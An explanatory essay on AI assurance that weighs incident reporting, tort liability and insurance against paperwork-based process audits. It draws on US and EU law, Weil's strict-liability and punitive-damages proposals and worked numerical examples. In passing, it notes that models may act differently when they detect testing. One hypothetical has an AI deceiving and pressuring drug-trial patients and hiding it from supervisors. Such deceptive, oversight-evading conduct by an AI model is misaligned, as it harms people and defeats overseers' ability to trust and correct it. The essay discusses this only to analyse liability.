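# Incident reports, liability and insurance as a check on process audits of AI

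## How audits of procedure lose touch with outcomes

AI assurance means checking an AI system and the company behind it so that customers, regulators and the public have grounds for trusting the system. Much of this work consists of process audits, which examine whether an organization has stated procedures, such as a testing plan or a rule about who may approve a release, and whether its staff follow them. A process auditor may look only briefly at how the system behaves in use. Both developers, which build AI models, and deployers, which put them to use, can commission these audits, and several US laws passed since 2025 rely on documents and audits of this kind.

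A company's procedures can be in good order while its AI system does harm, and three mechanisms respond to the harm itself. Mandatory incident reporting requires companies to tell a public authority about serious failures of their systems. Tort law lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury for compensation. Insurers can charge more to companies that cause more insured losses. Lawyers, economists and safety researchers disagree about whether these mechanisms can expose a failing procedure and make somebody correct it, and about how far to rely instead on checks made before anyone is harmed.

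### What a process auditor checks

A process audit starts from a criterion, which may be a statute, a technical standard or the company's own policy. The auditor reads the policy, interviews the staff responsible for applying it, and samples records, say 40 of the year's 300 releases, to check that each has the signatures and test results the policy requires. Accountants distinguish between whether a control is well designed, meaning it would reduce the risk if staff applied it, and whether it operates effectively, meaning staff did apply it throughout the period. Neither finding measures the harm the control is meant to prevent.

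AI auditors rely on evidence about procedure because outcomes are hard to test. A general-purpose model accepts almost any text as input, so no test set covers everything users will ask of it. The same model can behave differently once a deployer connects it to tools, customer data and other software, and it may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. Rare failures also take many tests to find. If a system fails each task independently with probability p, the chance that n test tasks show no failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). An assessor who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure therefore needs about 3/p tasks, which is 30,000 when the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. A person or program then has to judge whether each result was right.

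Developers also hesitate to give outsiders access. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), summarizing a report by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists worry about access to models, weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) and documentation among the reasons demand for outside assurance stays low. Policies and sign-off sheets expose less than weights do, so they are easier to hand over.

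### Power's argument

*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is the best-known account of what can go wrong with this kind of checking. It is mainly about Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, when auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Power argued that as organizations grow, inspecting their work directly becomes too expensive, so auditors check the organizations' own systems for controlling that work. He calls this the control of control. The organization then has to produce a record that an outsider can check. Managers put effort into that record because the auditor's opinion depends on it, and the record can improve while the work stays the same or gets worse.

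Power describes two ways audits can fail. In decoupling, a term he takes from the sociology of organizations, a compliance office produces the paperwork and shields everyone else from it, so the audit hardly affects the work. In colonization, staff reshape the work to suit the audit, as when a university department drops what assessors cannot score.

Power also argues, even more relevantly for AI, that nobody has an agreed measure of what an audit produces. A manufacturer of bad brakes learns about them from crashes, but an auditor who gives undeserved assurance may learn nothing, because a clean opinion looks the same whether the company is sound or lucky. When a scandal does reveal a failure, people usually call for more auditing. Power's evidence is history and cases rather than measurements, so the book explains how a record can diverge from the work it describes, but not how often this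 happens.

### The new AI rules mostly examine controls

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The statutory threshold for catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it treats as dangerous, its mitigations and its use of outside assessors.

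California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act specifies the subjects a developer must address but lets the developer set its own thresholds. On the face of the text, a developer that sets a lenient threshold and keeps to it has complied. The act does give some view of how models behave, since developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. But fines are for breaching the act's duties, so harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for one. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation, for lapses such as failing to publish a required document or making materially false statements about compliance.

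Illinois went further with SB 315, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to verification by independent third parties. From 1 January 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must retain an outside auditor every year to evaluate substantial compliance with the act and assess internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report. These audits should catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but a finding of compliance does not show whether the framework would protect anyone, because the developer wrote it.

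On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. No company has to hire one. An earlier draft, on the website of the California State Assembly, defined a covered audit as an audit or assessment of the AI system or model. The final text refers instead to "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law, though designated organizations may still test models. The companion law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarizes, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, and registered auditors must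 not have interests that would impair their independence.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the clauses. Each company is to run controls that monitor its models in training and in use. An internal team and an external auditor or evaluator each check that those controls work, and a committee of the board receives everyone's reports. Only the company's own controls monitor the models directly, and the other layers oversee that monitoring,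 which is very close to Power's control of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories have no common auditor and no single method of testing.

Outside assessors in California may eventually work more closely with the models themselves. Random Lengths News reported that on 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. The legislature has not enacted these proposals.

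### Outcome feedback as a loop

Outcome feedback is information or cost that comes from a system's real-world effects and reaches people who can change the system or its audit. It is a loop of four steps: an event happens, someone records it, someone incurs a cost or a duty because of it, and someone changes the system or the audit. If any step fails, the people in charge of the system carry on as before. Incident reporting, tort liability and insurance all start from the same events, but each carries out the remaining steps differently.

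| Mechanism | Who records the event | What attaches to it | Who can then change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reporting | The company, in a report to a public authority | A duty to notify, and perhaps to answer questions | The authority, through new rules or guidance; other companies that learn of the failure |
| Tort liability | The injured person, whose lawyers can obtain the company's documents | Compensation, legal costs and publicity | The company, to avoid the next suit |
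| Insurance | The policyholder, who files a claim | A higher premium, or an exclusion (a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy) | The company, to keep its cover affordable; the insurer, when it decides what to inspect |

Incident recording is already a weak point. For *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. They found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. They also count improvement through review after an incident, the last step in the loop, among the most evident gaps.

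Insurance can fail to correct a flawed audit if insurers base premiums on the audit itself. Wahl relays the hope that insurers will offer lower premiums to companies that buy independent assurance, but concedes that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing. Wahl's employer, Armilla, sells AI liability cover and so has a stake in the prediction. A discount for passing an audit builds any mistakes by the auditor into the price, and premiums reflect outcomes only when insurers adjust them in response to claims.

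California's laws on auditors do little to connect audits to outcomes. Under SB 813, a designated organization reports each year on its standards and methods, its governance and funding, and any changes to its application, but it need not report whether the systems it assessed later harmed anyone. When the state decides whether to suspend a designation, it must consider factors such as broken standards, misrepresentation and conflicts of interest. A harmful system that passed its assessment would count only if it cast doubt on the assessor's competence. AB 1405 lets members of the public report an auditor's misconduct, but missing a dangerous fault while following every rule is not misconduct. The agency could still add outcomes to its procedures before 2028. Courts can also examine the facts themselves, because SB 813 makes an audit relevant to a suit over harm but not decisive. That is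 well short of a safe harbor, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

### An invented company

Suppose a company sells an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to sort customers' documents. The agent handles 200,000 tasks a month. In 1 of every 10,000 tasks, usually when two folders have almost the same name, it deletes files that the customer wanted to keep. That makes 20 deletions a month, or 240 a year.

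In December, the auditor finds a written rule that every new version must pass 500 test tasks before release, and records of the year's 12 releases, each with 500 passes and a manager's signature. She also finds a complaints procedure that requires support staff to restore lost files within one working day, and a log showing that they did so 97 percent of the time. She correctly reports no significant exceptions, since the tests did take place. But at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, 500 test tasks miss the fault about 95 times in 100, and even the whole year's 6,000 test tasks would miss it about 55 times in 100.

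Suppose that 96 of the 240 customers notice the loss that year and complain, and that 12 of them claim compensation. The company's insurer pays each of the 12 $15,000, or $180,000 in all. Anyone who reads the 96 complaints together learns that the agent deletes files, which is not in the audit report, and will probably notice the similar folder names. The auditor had the complaints log in December, but her criterion covered only how fast staff replied. The claims show what the fault costs in compensation. The company can then make the agent ask before it deletes anything, and the auditor can add a check of the deletion log against what customers requested.

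Complaints are also imperfect evidence. Dividing 96 complaints by 2.4 million tasks gives a failure rate of 1 in 25,000, but the true rate was 1 in 10,000, because another 144 affected customers never noticed or never wrote in. A competitor with the same agent and a hundredth of the traffic would cause two or three deletions a year and receive perhaps one complaint, too few to show a pattern.

### Leading and lagging indicators

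Safety engineers divide such measurements into leading indicators, which are available before harm occurs, and lagging indicators, which count harm that has already occurred. Leading indicators include the share of releases that were tested, the number of known faults still open, and the time staff take to fix them. Lagging indicators include deletions, complaints and claims paid. Near misses fall in between, since they follow from a real fault but precede any injury. A process audit consists almost entirely of leading indicators, so its value depends on whether those indicators predict harm. The only way to find out is to compare them with lagging indicators. If companies with perfect test records delete as many files per task as companies with patchy records, the test record does not predict deletions, and an auditor who relies on it should look for a different indicator.

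Lagging indicators can also mislead when they track the wrong harm. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. BP had taken its improving rate of personal injuries, such as those from slips and falls, as a sign that its refineries were safe. A review panel under the former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that managers could learn little from the injury rate about the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases, and recommended that BP develop leading and lagging indicators for those hazards.

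## The case for tort liability

Supporters of tort liability point out that when a company's AI system injures someone, the company pays damages based on the injury, not on its paperwork. A testing policy costs money to maintain, and it saves the company money only by preventing injuries, not by satisfying an auditor. On this view, managers have a financial reason to find out whether their procedures work, and no regulator has to choose the procedures for them.

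The strength of the argument depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so paperwork cannot protect it. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and good records are evidence of care. American law mostly applies negligence to this kind of harm, so some of the strongest supporters of liability want to change the law before relying on it.

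### Who makes the argument

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked out the position in the most detail. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) treats AI risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who create it. The textbook remedy is to make the creators pay. A tax does this well for carbon dioxide, because economists can estimate roughly how much each ton adds to global warming, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular smokestack. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be guesswork, because nobody can say how much a given training decision adds to the risk, but that investigators will often be able to trace an injury to one system and the companies behind it.

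Weil also thinks regulators are badly placed to write the rules. Laboratories understand their models better than any agency does, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. An agency can make companies adopt established precautions but can do little to make them look for new ones, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates frontier AI directly.

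Officials in the Trump administration have reached a similar conclusion. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, believe existing liability law would work better than new rules. President Trump has added that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his own research, Weil instead finds existing law inadequate because victims have to prove negligence and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim.

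A 2024 primer from RAND, an American research institute, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that AI developers already face substantial exposure under existing tort law, particularly if they neglect the safety practices of leading companies. It also concluded that nobody can be sure how courts will apply old principles to AI. Saunders-Medina (2025), in *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*, summarizes a RAND panel held in October 2024, whose members included a litigator and an insurance association's vice president. Panelists valued judges' ability to decide new kinds of cases without waiting for a statute. They also warned that judges often lack technical expertise, that states may reach different answers, and that courts act only after the harm. The panelists did not all agree, and RAND did not test their opinions.

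### The Hand formula

The best-known definition of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Few precautions eliminate a risk, so economists usually compare the cost of the precaution with the amount by which it reduces the expected loss.

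Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $500 million loss, and a monitoring tool that costs $2 million a year would cut the chance to 1 percent. The tool would reduce the expected annual loss from $10 million to $5 million. That saving exceeds the tool's cost, so a company that does without it is negligent. If the tool cost $6 million a year, leaving it out would be reasonable, and under a negligence rule the victims of an accident would recover nothing.

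This table gives the company's expected yearly cost, including the tool and any damages, assuming that a jury that finds negligence blames the whole accident on the missing tool.

| Liability rule | Company omits the tool | Company buys the tool |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million |
| Negligence, and the court applies the Hand formula | $10 million | $2 million |
| Negligence, and the court accepts industry custom as reasonable care | $0 | $2 million |
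| Strict liability | $10 million | $7 million |

A company that wants to keep its costs down buys the tool both under strict liability and under a negligence rule that courts apply correctly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), whose author works for an AI insurer, lists some of the idealized assumptions behind results like these, including perfect information and courts that work properly. The company must also be able to pay the damages, because a judgment-proof company, which cannot, has less reason to take care.

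### When the whole industry omits the precaution

Companies may not buy a safety tool if none of their competitors has it. In principle, following industry custom is no defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a storm sank barges whose tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can fall behind what reasonable care requires. In practice, though, the injured person has to identify the missing precaution and persuade a jury that it was worth its cost and would have prevented the accident. Juries often take common practice as a guide to what is reasonable.

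If the company in the example omits the tool, it faces expected damages of $10 million a year multiplied by the chance that a jury finds it negligent, so buying the tool is cheaper once that chance exceeds 20 percent. If jurors also doubt that the tool would have prevented the accident, the company is less likely to lose and may not buy the tool. Negligence liability can still push companies beyond current custom if plaintiffs can find the precaution and explain it.

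In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines a developer that does all the standard safety work before releasing a model, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. A criminal then gets past the safeguards and uses the model to run an enormous online scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Courts also tend not to question the activity itself. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, and seldom whether the trip was worth making in such a large vehicle. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining how a company tested its model but not whether the company should have released it at all.

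He proposes strict liability, which American courts already apply to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, where a significant risk remains even when everybody is careful. A strictly liable company has to pay for accidents that it could not yet have prevented, so it has a reason to invent precautions. In the example, the company that buys the tool still expects to pay $5 million a year in damages. If $1 million of research a year would halve the remaining risk, it would cut the company's expected damages by $2.5 million a year. Under negligence, the company has already met its duty, so the research would save it nothing.

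Courts would have to stretch existing doctrine to impose strict liability for harm from AI. The doctrine covers uncommon activities, and although very few companies train frontier models, millions of people use them. It has also traditionally applied to physical harm, and many losses from AI are financial. Weil accepts that a legislature might need to act. Under strict liability, the parties would still argue over whether the system caused the injury, but not over what counts as reasonable care, on which experts disagree.

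Some developers have favored liability that depends on the safety procedures a developer followed. In 2024 Anthropic wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The company supported holding developers responsible after an actual catastrophe if their safety protocols had fallen short of best practices and this had materially contributed to the harm. Weil objects that the best current practices may not be good enough, because making advanced AI safe is an unsolved research problem. A developer that followed them could cause a catastrophe without being liable.

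### A negligence trial examines the procedures again

Because a negligence case is about the defendant's conduct, lawyers use much of the same evidence that an auditor reads. In the invented example from the previous section, a company's AI agent deleted customers' files about once in 10,000 tasks, although every release had passed 500 tests. If a customer sues for negligence, the company will produce the test records and signatures to show that it took care.

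The customer's lawyer has advantages that the auditor lacked. She can use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, to get the complaints log and the engineers' messages. She can question the engineers under oath and call a statistician to explain that 500 tests would miss the fault 95 times in 100. The auditor judged the company against its own rule, but jurors can decide that the rule was inadequate. They can also ask why the agent did not request confirmation before deleting anything.

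In a negligence trial, the verdict depends on whether the jurors think the company behaved reasonably. If its testing impresses them, the customer recovers nothing, and the company learns that its records protected it whether or not the tests could find the fault. Managers therefore have some reason to produce records that would look good at trial, and they may hesitate to write down doubts that a plaintiff could read to a jury. In a strict liability trial, the lawyers would mostly discuss whether the agent deleted the files and what the files were worth, and would hardly mention how many tests the company ran.

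### Weil's use of punitive damages

Compensation alone can leave a company paying much less than the harm it causes. In the invented example, 240 customers lost files in a year and 12 of them received $15,000 each, which cost the company $180,000. If the other 228 lost as much, the total harm was $3.6 million. Law-and-economics scholars justify punitive damages partly as a way to close this gap. On that reasoning, because only 1 victim in 20 collects, a court would award each successful claimant 20 times the loss, or $300,000, and the company would pay the full $3.6 million.

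Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* extends this reasoning to catastrophes, whose victims may never be able to collect damages. A disaster could bankrupt the company and exceed any insurance it could buy, and an even worse one could leave no working courts. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from events of this kind. He proposes collecting the expected cost of a catastrophe earlier, through punitive damages in ordinary cases that involve the same underlying danger.

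Suppose a weakness in an AI system has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, and a 1 percent chance of causing a smaller failure that the company can pay for. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 million a year, but the company can ignore most of it because it does not have $100 billion. If a court would add $100 million in punitive damages to the smaller case, the company expects to pay an extra 1 percent of $100 million, or $1 million a year. It then has as much reason to fix the weakness as it would if it could pay for the catastrophe in full.

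Weil's example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred patients suffer harm worth $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe with an average cost of $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

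Weil's calculation omits the chance that the smaller failure happens in the first place. The $2 billion is the right amount if there is one catastrophe for every 500 failures like the drug trial, because 500 awards of $2 billion add up to $1 trillion. But if 0.2 percent is the total risk from deploying the system, and only 1 deployment in 10 leads to a failure that reaches court, the company expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The jury would then have to multiply the award by 10. A court that used Weil's method would need to estimate how often such failures occur as well as the risk of catastrophe.

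The frequency of smaller failures also limits how large a catastrophe punitive damages can account for. Weil's rule of thumb is that if 1,000 smaller failures occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for losses up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount. If that amount is $1 billion, they can account for a $1 trillion disaster. If only 10 smaller failures occur for every catastrophe, they can account for $10 billion, and the company can disregard any losses beyond that.

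### Objections and replies

American law does not currently allow awards like the one in the drug-trial example. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a plaintiff could rarely prove against an AI company. Weil replies that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, and that such conduct need not be malicious. He thinks state courts have the power to drop the requirement, but admits that they could not easily do so for AI alone and that legislation is the more likely route.

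Legislation would not remove the constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court said that few awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil has some support in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But most of that potential harm was to the other party in the case, whereas most victims of Weil's imagined catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit. Weil's proposal depends on judges distinguishing a charge for risk from punishment, which they might do.

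Jurors would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Weil concedes that this is difficult, but points out that any regulator deciding how strict to be makes the same estimate, at least implicitly. A jury makes it later, with a real failure to study and expert witnesses on both sides. This is a fair reply to people who think regulation avoids the problem, but it is less reassuring about the consequences of a mistake, because the award is proportional to the estimate. If one expert in the drug-trial case says 0.02 percent and another says 2 percent, the punitive damages range from $200 million to $20 billion.

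Another worry is that companies would prevent the embarrassing small failures and leave the catastrophic risk alone. A developer could train a model never to lie to patients in drug trials without making it any more trustworthy elsewhere. Weil acknowledges the problem in a discussion of his research summary. He would base punitive damages on how much the cheapest ways of preventing the small failure would also reduce the large risk. If they would not reduce it at all, there would be no punitive award. This approach is sensible in principle, but it gives the jury another quantity to estimate.

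Critics of strict liability say that it would slow innovation. Weil answers that developers who pay for harm will hold back only when the expected harm exceeds the benefits, and that they should hold back then. But developers could hold back too much if society gains more from AI than they can charge for it, since they would bear all the costs and receive only part of the benefit. Weil's solution is to subsidize useful research directly. He notes that Congress already spends billions on such subsidies, though he accepts that people can dispute how well it targets them.

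Courts are also slow, and overconfident executives may not worry about lawsuits. Weil would have legislatures set the rules in advance, because companies respond to the damages they expect to pay. He would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so that a more cautious insurer can influence what they deploy. He was still proposing the same combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages in February 2026, according to Harvard College's announcement of a talk he gave that month.

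He concedes other limits. The proposal works badly if small incidents that warn of larger ones are rare, or if developers expect them to be. Nobody could sue over election disinformation, and courts could not trace some long chains of cause and effect. For example, if one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the resulting race leads another company to release something dangerous, the first company would owe nothing. Judgments are also hard to enforce abroad, and liability has less effect on governments, which matters if states take over AI development.

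### Where the law stands

The most important American cases so far concern chatbots and suicide. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with fictional characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. As Saunders-Medina notes, her claims included strict product liability, negligence and breach of Florida's consumer protection law. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to rule that the chatbot's words were constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether they were liable.

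In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits against the company followed that November. The Raine complaint includes strict liability and negligence claims and alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing short to release a model sooner. A jury that reached the negligence claim would have to examine OpenAI's release process, much as an auditor would.

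Courts have not settled how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the deployer that builds a product on it, both of which affect what the system does. According to Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, whom Eastland quotes, it is also unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they tell models to do. The panelists at RAND expected some litigation to move toward developers. For instance, victims of a data breach usually sue the company that lost the data, but if the attackers used an AI system, they may sue its developer too.

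How damages are divided affects incentives as well as fairness. In the earlier example, the $2 million tool reduced expected losses by $5 million. If only the developer can install the tool, and it expects to bear less than 40 percent of the damages, it would save less than $2 million and have no financial reason to buy the tool. The deployer could pay the developer to install it, but only if the deployer knows about the risk and has the bargaining power to negotiate. A California statute signed in October 2025, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and blame one another.

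The European Union has gone further toward strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, and manufacturers must compensate people injured by defective products, who do not have to prove fault. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that its product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

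The directive still falls short of what Weil wants. It compensates only individuals, and covers lost data only if the data had no professional use, so most of the invented company's customers would probably get nothing. Companies can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defense. Weil most wants developers to pay for failures that nobody yet knows how to detect, because paying would give them a reason to do the research.

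The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal that the European Commission made in 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. Victims who cannot use the product rules therefore depend on each country's negligence law.

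Two bills in the US Congress would change the incentives in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish specified documents about the model and keep them current. Neither bill had become law by October 2026, when Eastland found that the administration was still relying on existing law.

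The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, includes an auditing scheme. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a federal center would write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and license auditors, who would check large developers' compliance twice a year. The center could refer problems to the Attorney General.

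### Safe harbors and SB 813

The RISE Act's protection is a safe harbor, which a developer earns by meeting stated conditions. Supporters of safe harbors want to encourage companies to accept outside checks they would otherwise avoid, and some of the RAND panelists recommended safe harbors as a reward for meeting governance standards. But a company that has earned complete protection pays nothing for harm that the conditions fail to prevent. If certification does not require the $2 million monitoring tool, a certified company, like one whose court accepts industry custom, pays nothing if it omits the tool and $2 million if it buys it.

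California's SB 813 originally included a shield of this kind. Under the March 2025 version, analyzed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), private organizations chosen by the state attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a product was certified at the time of an injury, anyone sued for personal injury or property damage would have had a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer.

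The committee's analysis predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety, because a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than certification required. Deployers might even avoid investigating a system's dangers so that nobody could later accuse them of intending the harm. Competing certifiers would also be tempted to lower their standards to attract clients. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

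The legislature then removed the protection in stages. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the complete defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. The court would presume due care until the injured person produced admissible evidence against it. This was a much weaker protection, because a plaintiff in a negligence case would need such evidence anyway. The presumption was still in the bill in May, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026 the Senate's floor analysis no longer listed it among the bill's provisions.

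The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 has no liability shield, and an audit counts only as evidence. According to the text in GovBuddy, failing to meet one of the state's standards does not by itself make a company liable. A developer can therefore show the jury its audit, and the plaintiff can argue that the audit missed the fault. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the original bill, said courts could already do something close to this.

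Wahl reports that the Partnership on AI saw the appeal of the original shield as an incentive to seek outside assessment. But the Partnership doubted that a blanket exemption would divide risk fairly between developers and the public while methods of evaluating AI remain immature. The signed law avoids that danger, but also gives companies less reason to hire an auditor.

Before the bill was signed, amendments also removed two provisions that bear on whether audits respond to harm. The March 2025 version would have let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a system it had certified caused significant harm, and it would have required certifiers to plan for developers to send them incident reports.

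## The case for insurers as inspectors

The main reason for wanting insurers to inspect AI companies is that they have to pay claims when they mistake good paperwork for a safe system. Under SB 813, by contrast, an organization that approves an AI system pays nothing if the system later hurts someone. Insurers can also demand evidence before they sell a policy, and each claim gives them a chance to learn what went wrong.

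Lawyers have long compared insurers to regulators. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* identifies seven activities in which liability insurers act somewhat like regulators, including risk-based pricing, loss-prevention services and claims management. In a 2012 paper, condensed in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the best-known argument for relying on insurers. They point out that government regulators have no general advantage in information and that their pay does not depend on results.

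But insurance also weakens the incentives that liability creates. A company whose policy pays for accidents loses less when one happens, a problem known as moral hazard, so insurers have to give it other reasons to be careful. Insurers also depend on liability law, since a company that owes its victims nothing has little reason to buy liability cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) criticized a draft report for California for implying that insurance without liability would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

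### How an insurer builds a premium

An insurer sets a premium by adding a loading to the expected loss, which is the expected number of claims multiplied by their average cost. The loading covers staff, commissions, profit and the capital the insurer must hold against bad years. In the invented example of the company whose AI agent deletes customers' files, the insurer paid 12 claims of $15,000, so its expected loss is $180,000 a year. Trout puts insurers' usual target loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims, at 40 to 60 percent. At 60 percent the company would pay $300,000 a year, including a $120,000 loading, and at 40 percent it would pay $450,000.

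If the premium never changed, the company would save nothing on compensation by fixing the agent. A deductible, the part of each claim that the policyholder pays, restores some of the incentive to fix it. With a deductible of $5,000, the company would pay $60,000 a year toward the 12 claims and the insurer would pay $120,000.

The insurer can also set conditions of cover. It might require the agent to ask for confirmation before it deletes anything, and refuse to pay if the company has switched this off. Such a condition can work even if the insurer doesn't know how many deletions it prevents, but the insurer must choose the right safeguard and check that the company uses it, so it may send an inspector. The inspector may discover the fault by running the agent on folders with nearly identical names, whereas reading the test records and signatures would reveal only what the process auditor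 learned.

Finally, the insurer can use experience rating, which means raising or lowering next year's premium according to the company's own claims. Of these tools, it depends most directly on actual harm, but it works well only for companies with many claims.

### When a premium can reflect a company's own record

A company with no claims in a year may have been careful or lucky. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, deal with this by mixing the company's own record with the average for similar companies. The weight on the company's own record is

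Z = n/(n + k)

where n is the amount of evidence in that record, measured here by the number of claims the insurer would expect from a company of that size. The constant k is large when luck explains most of the differences between companies' records, and small when some companies really are much safer than others.

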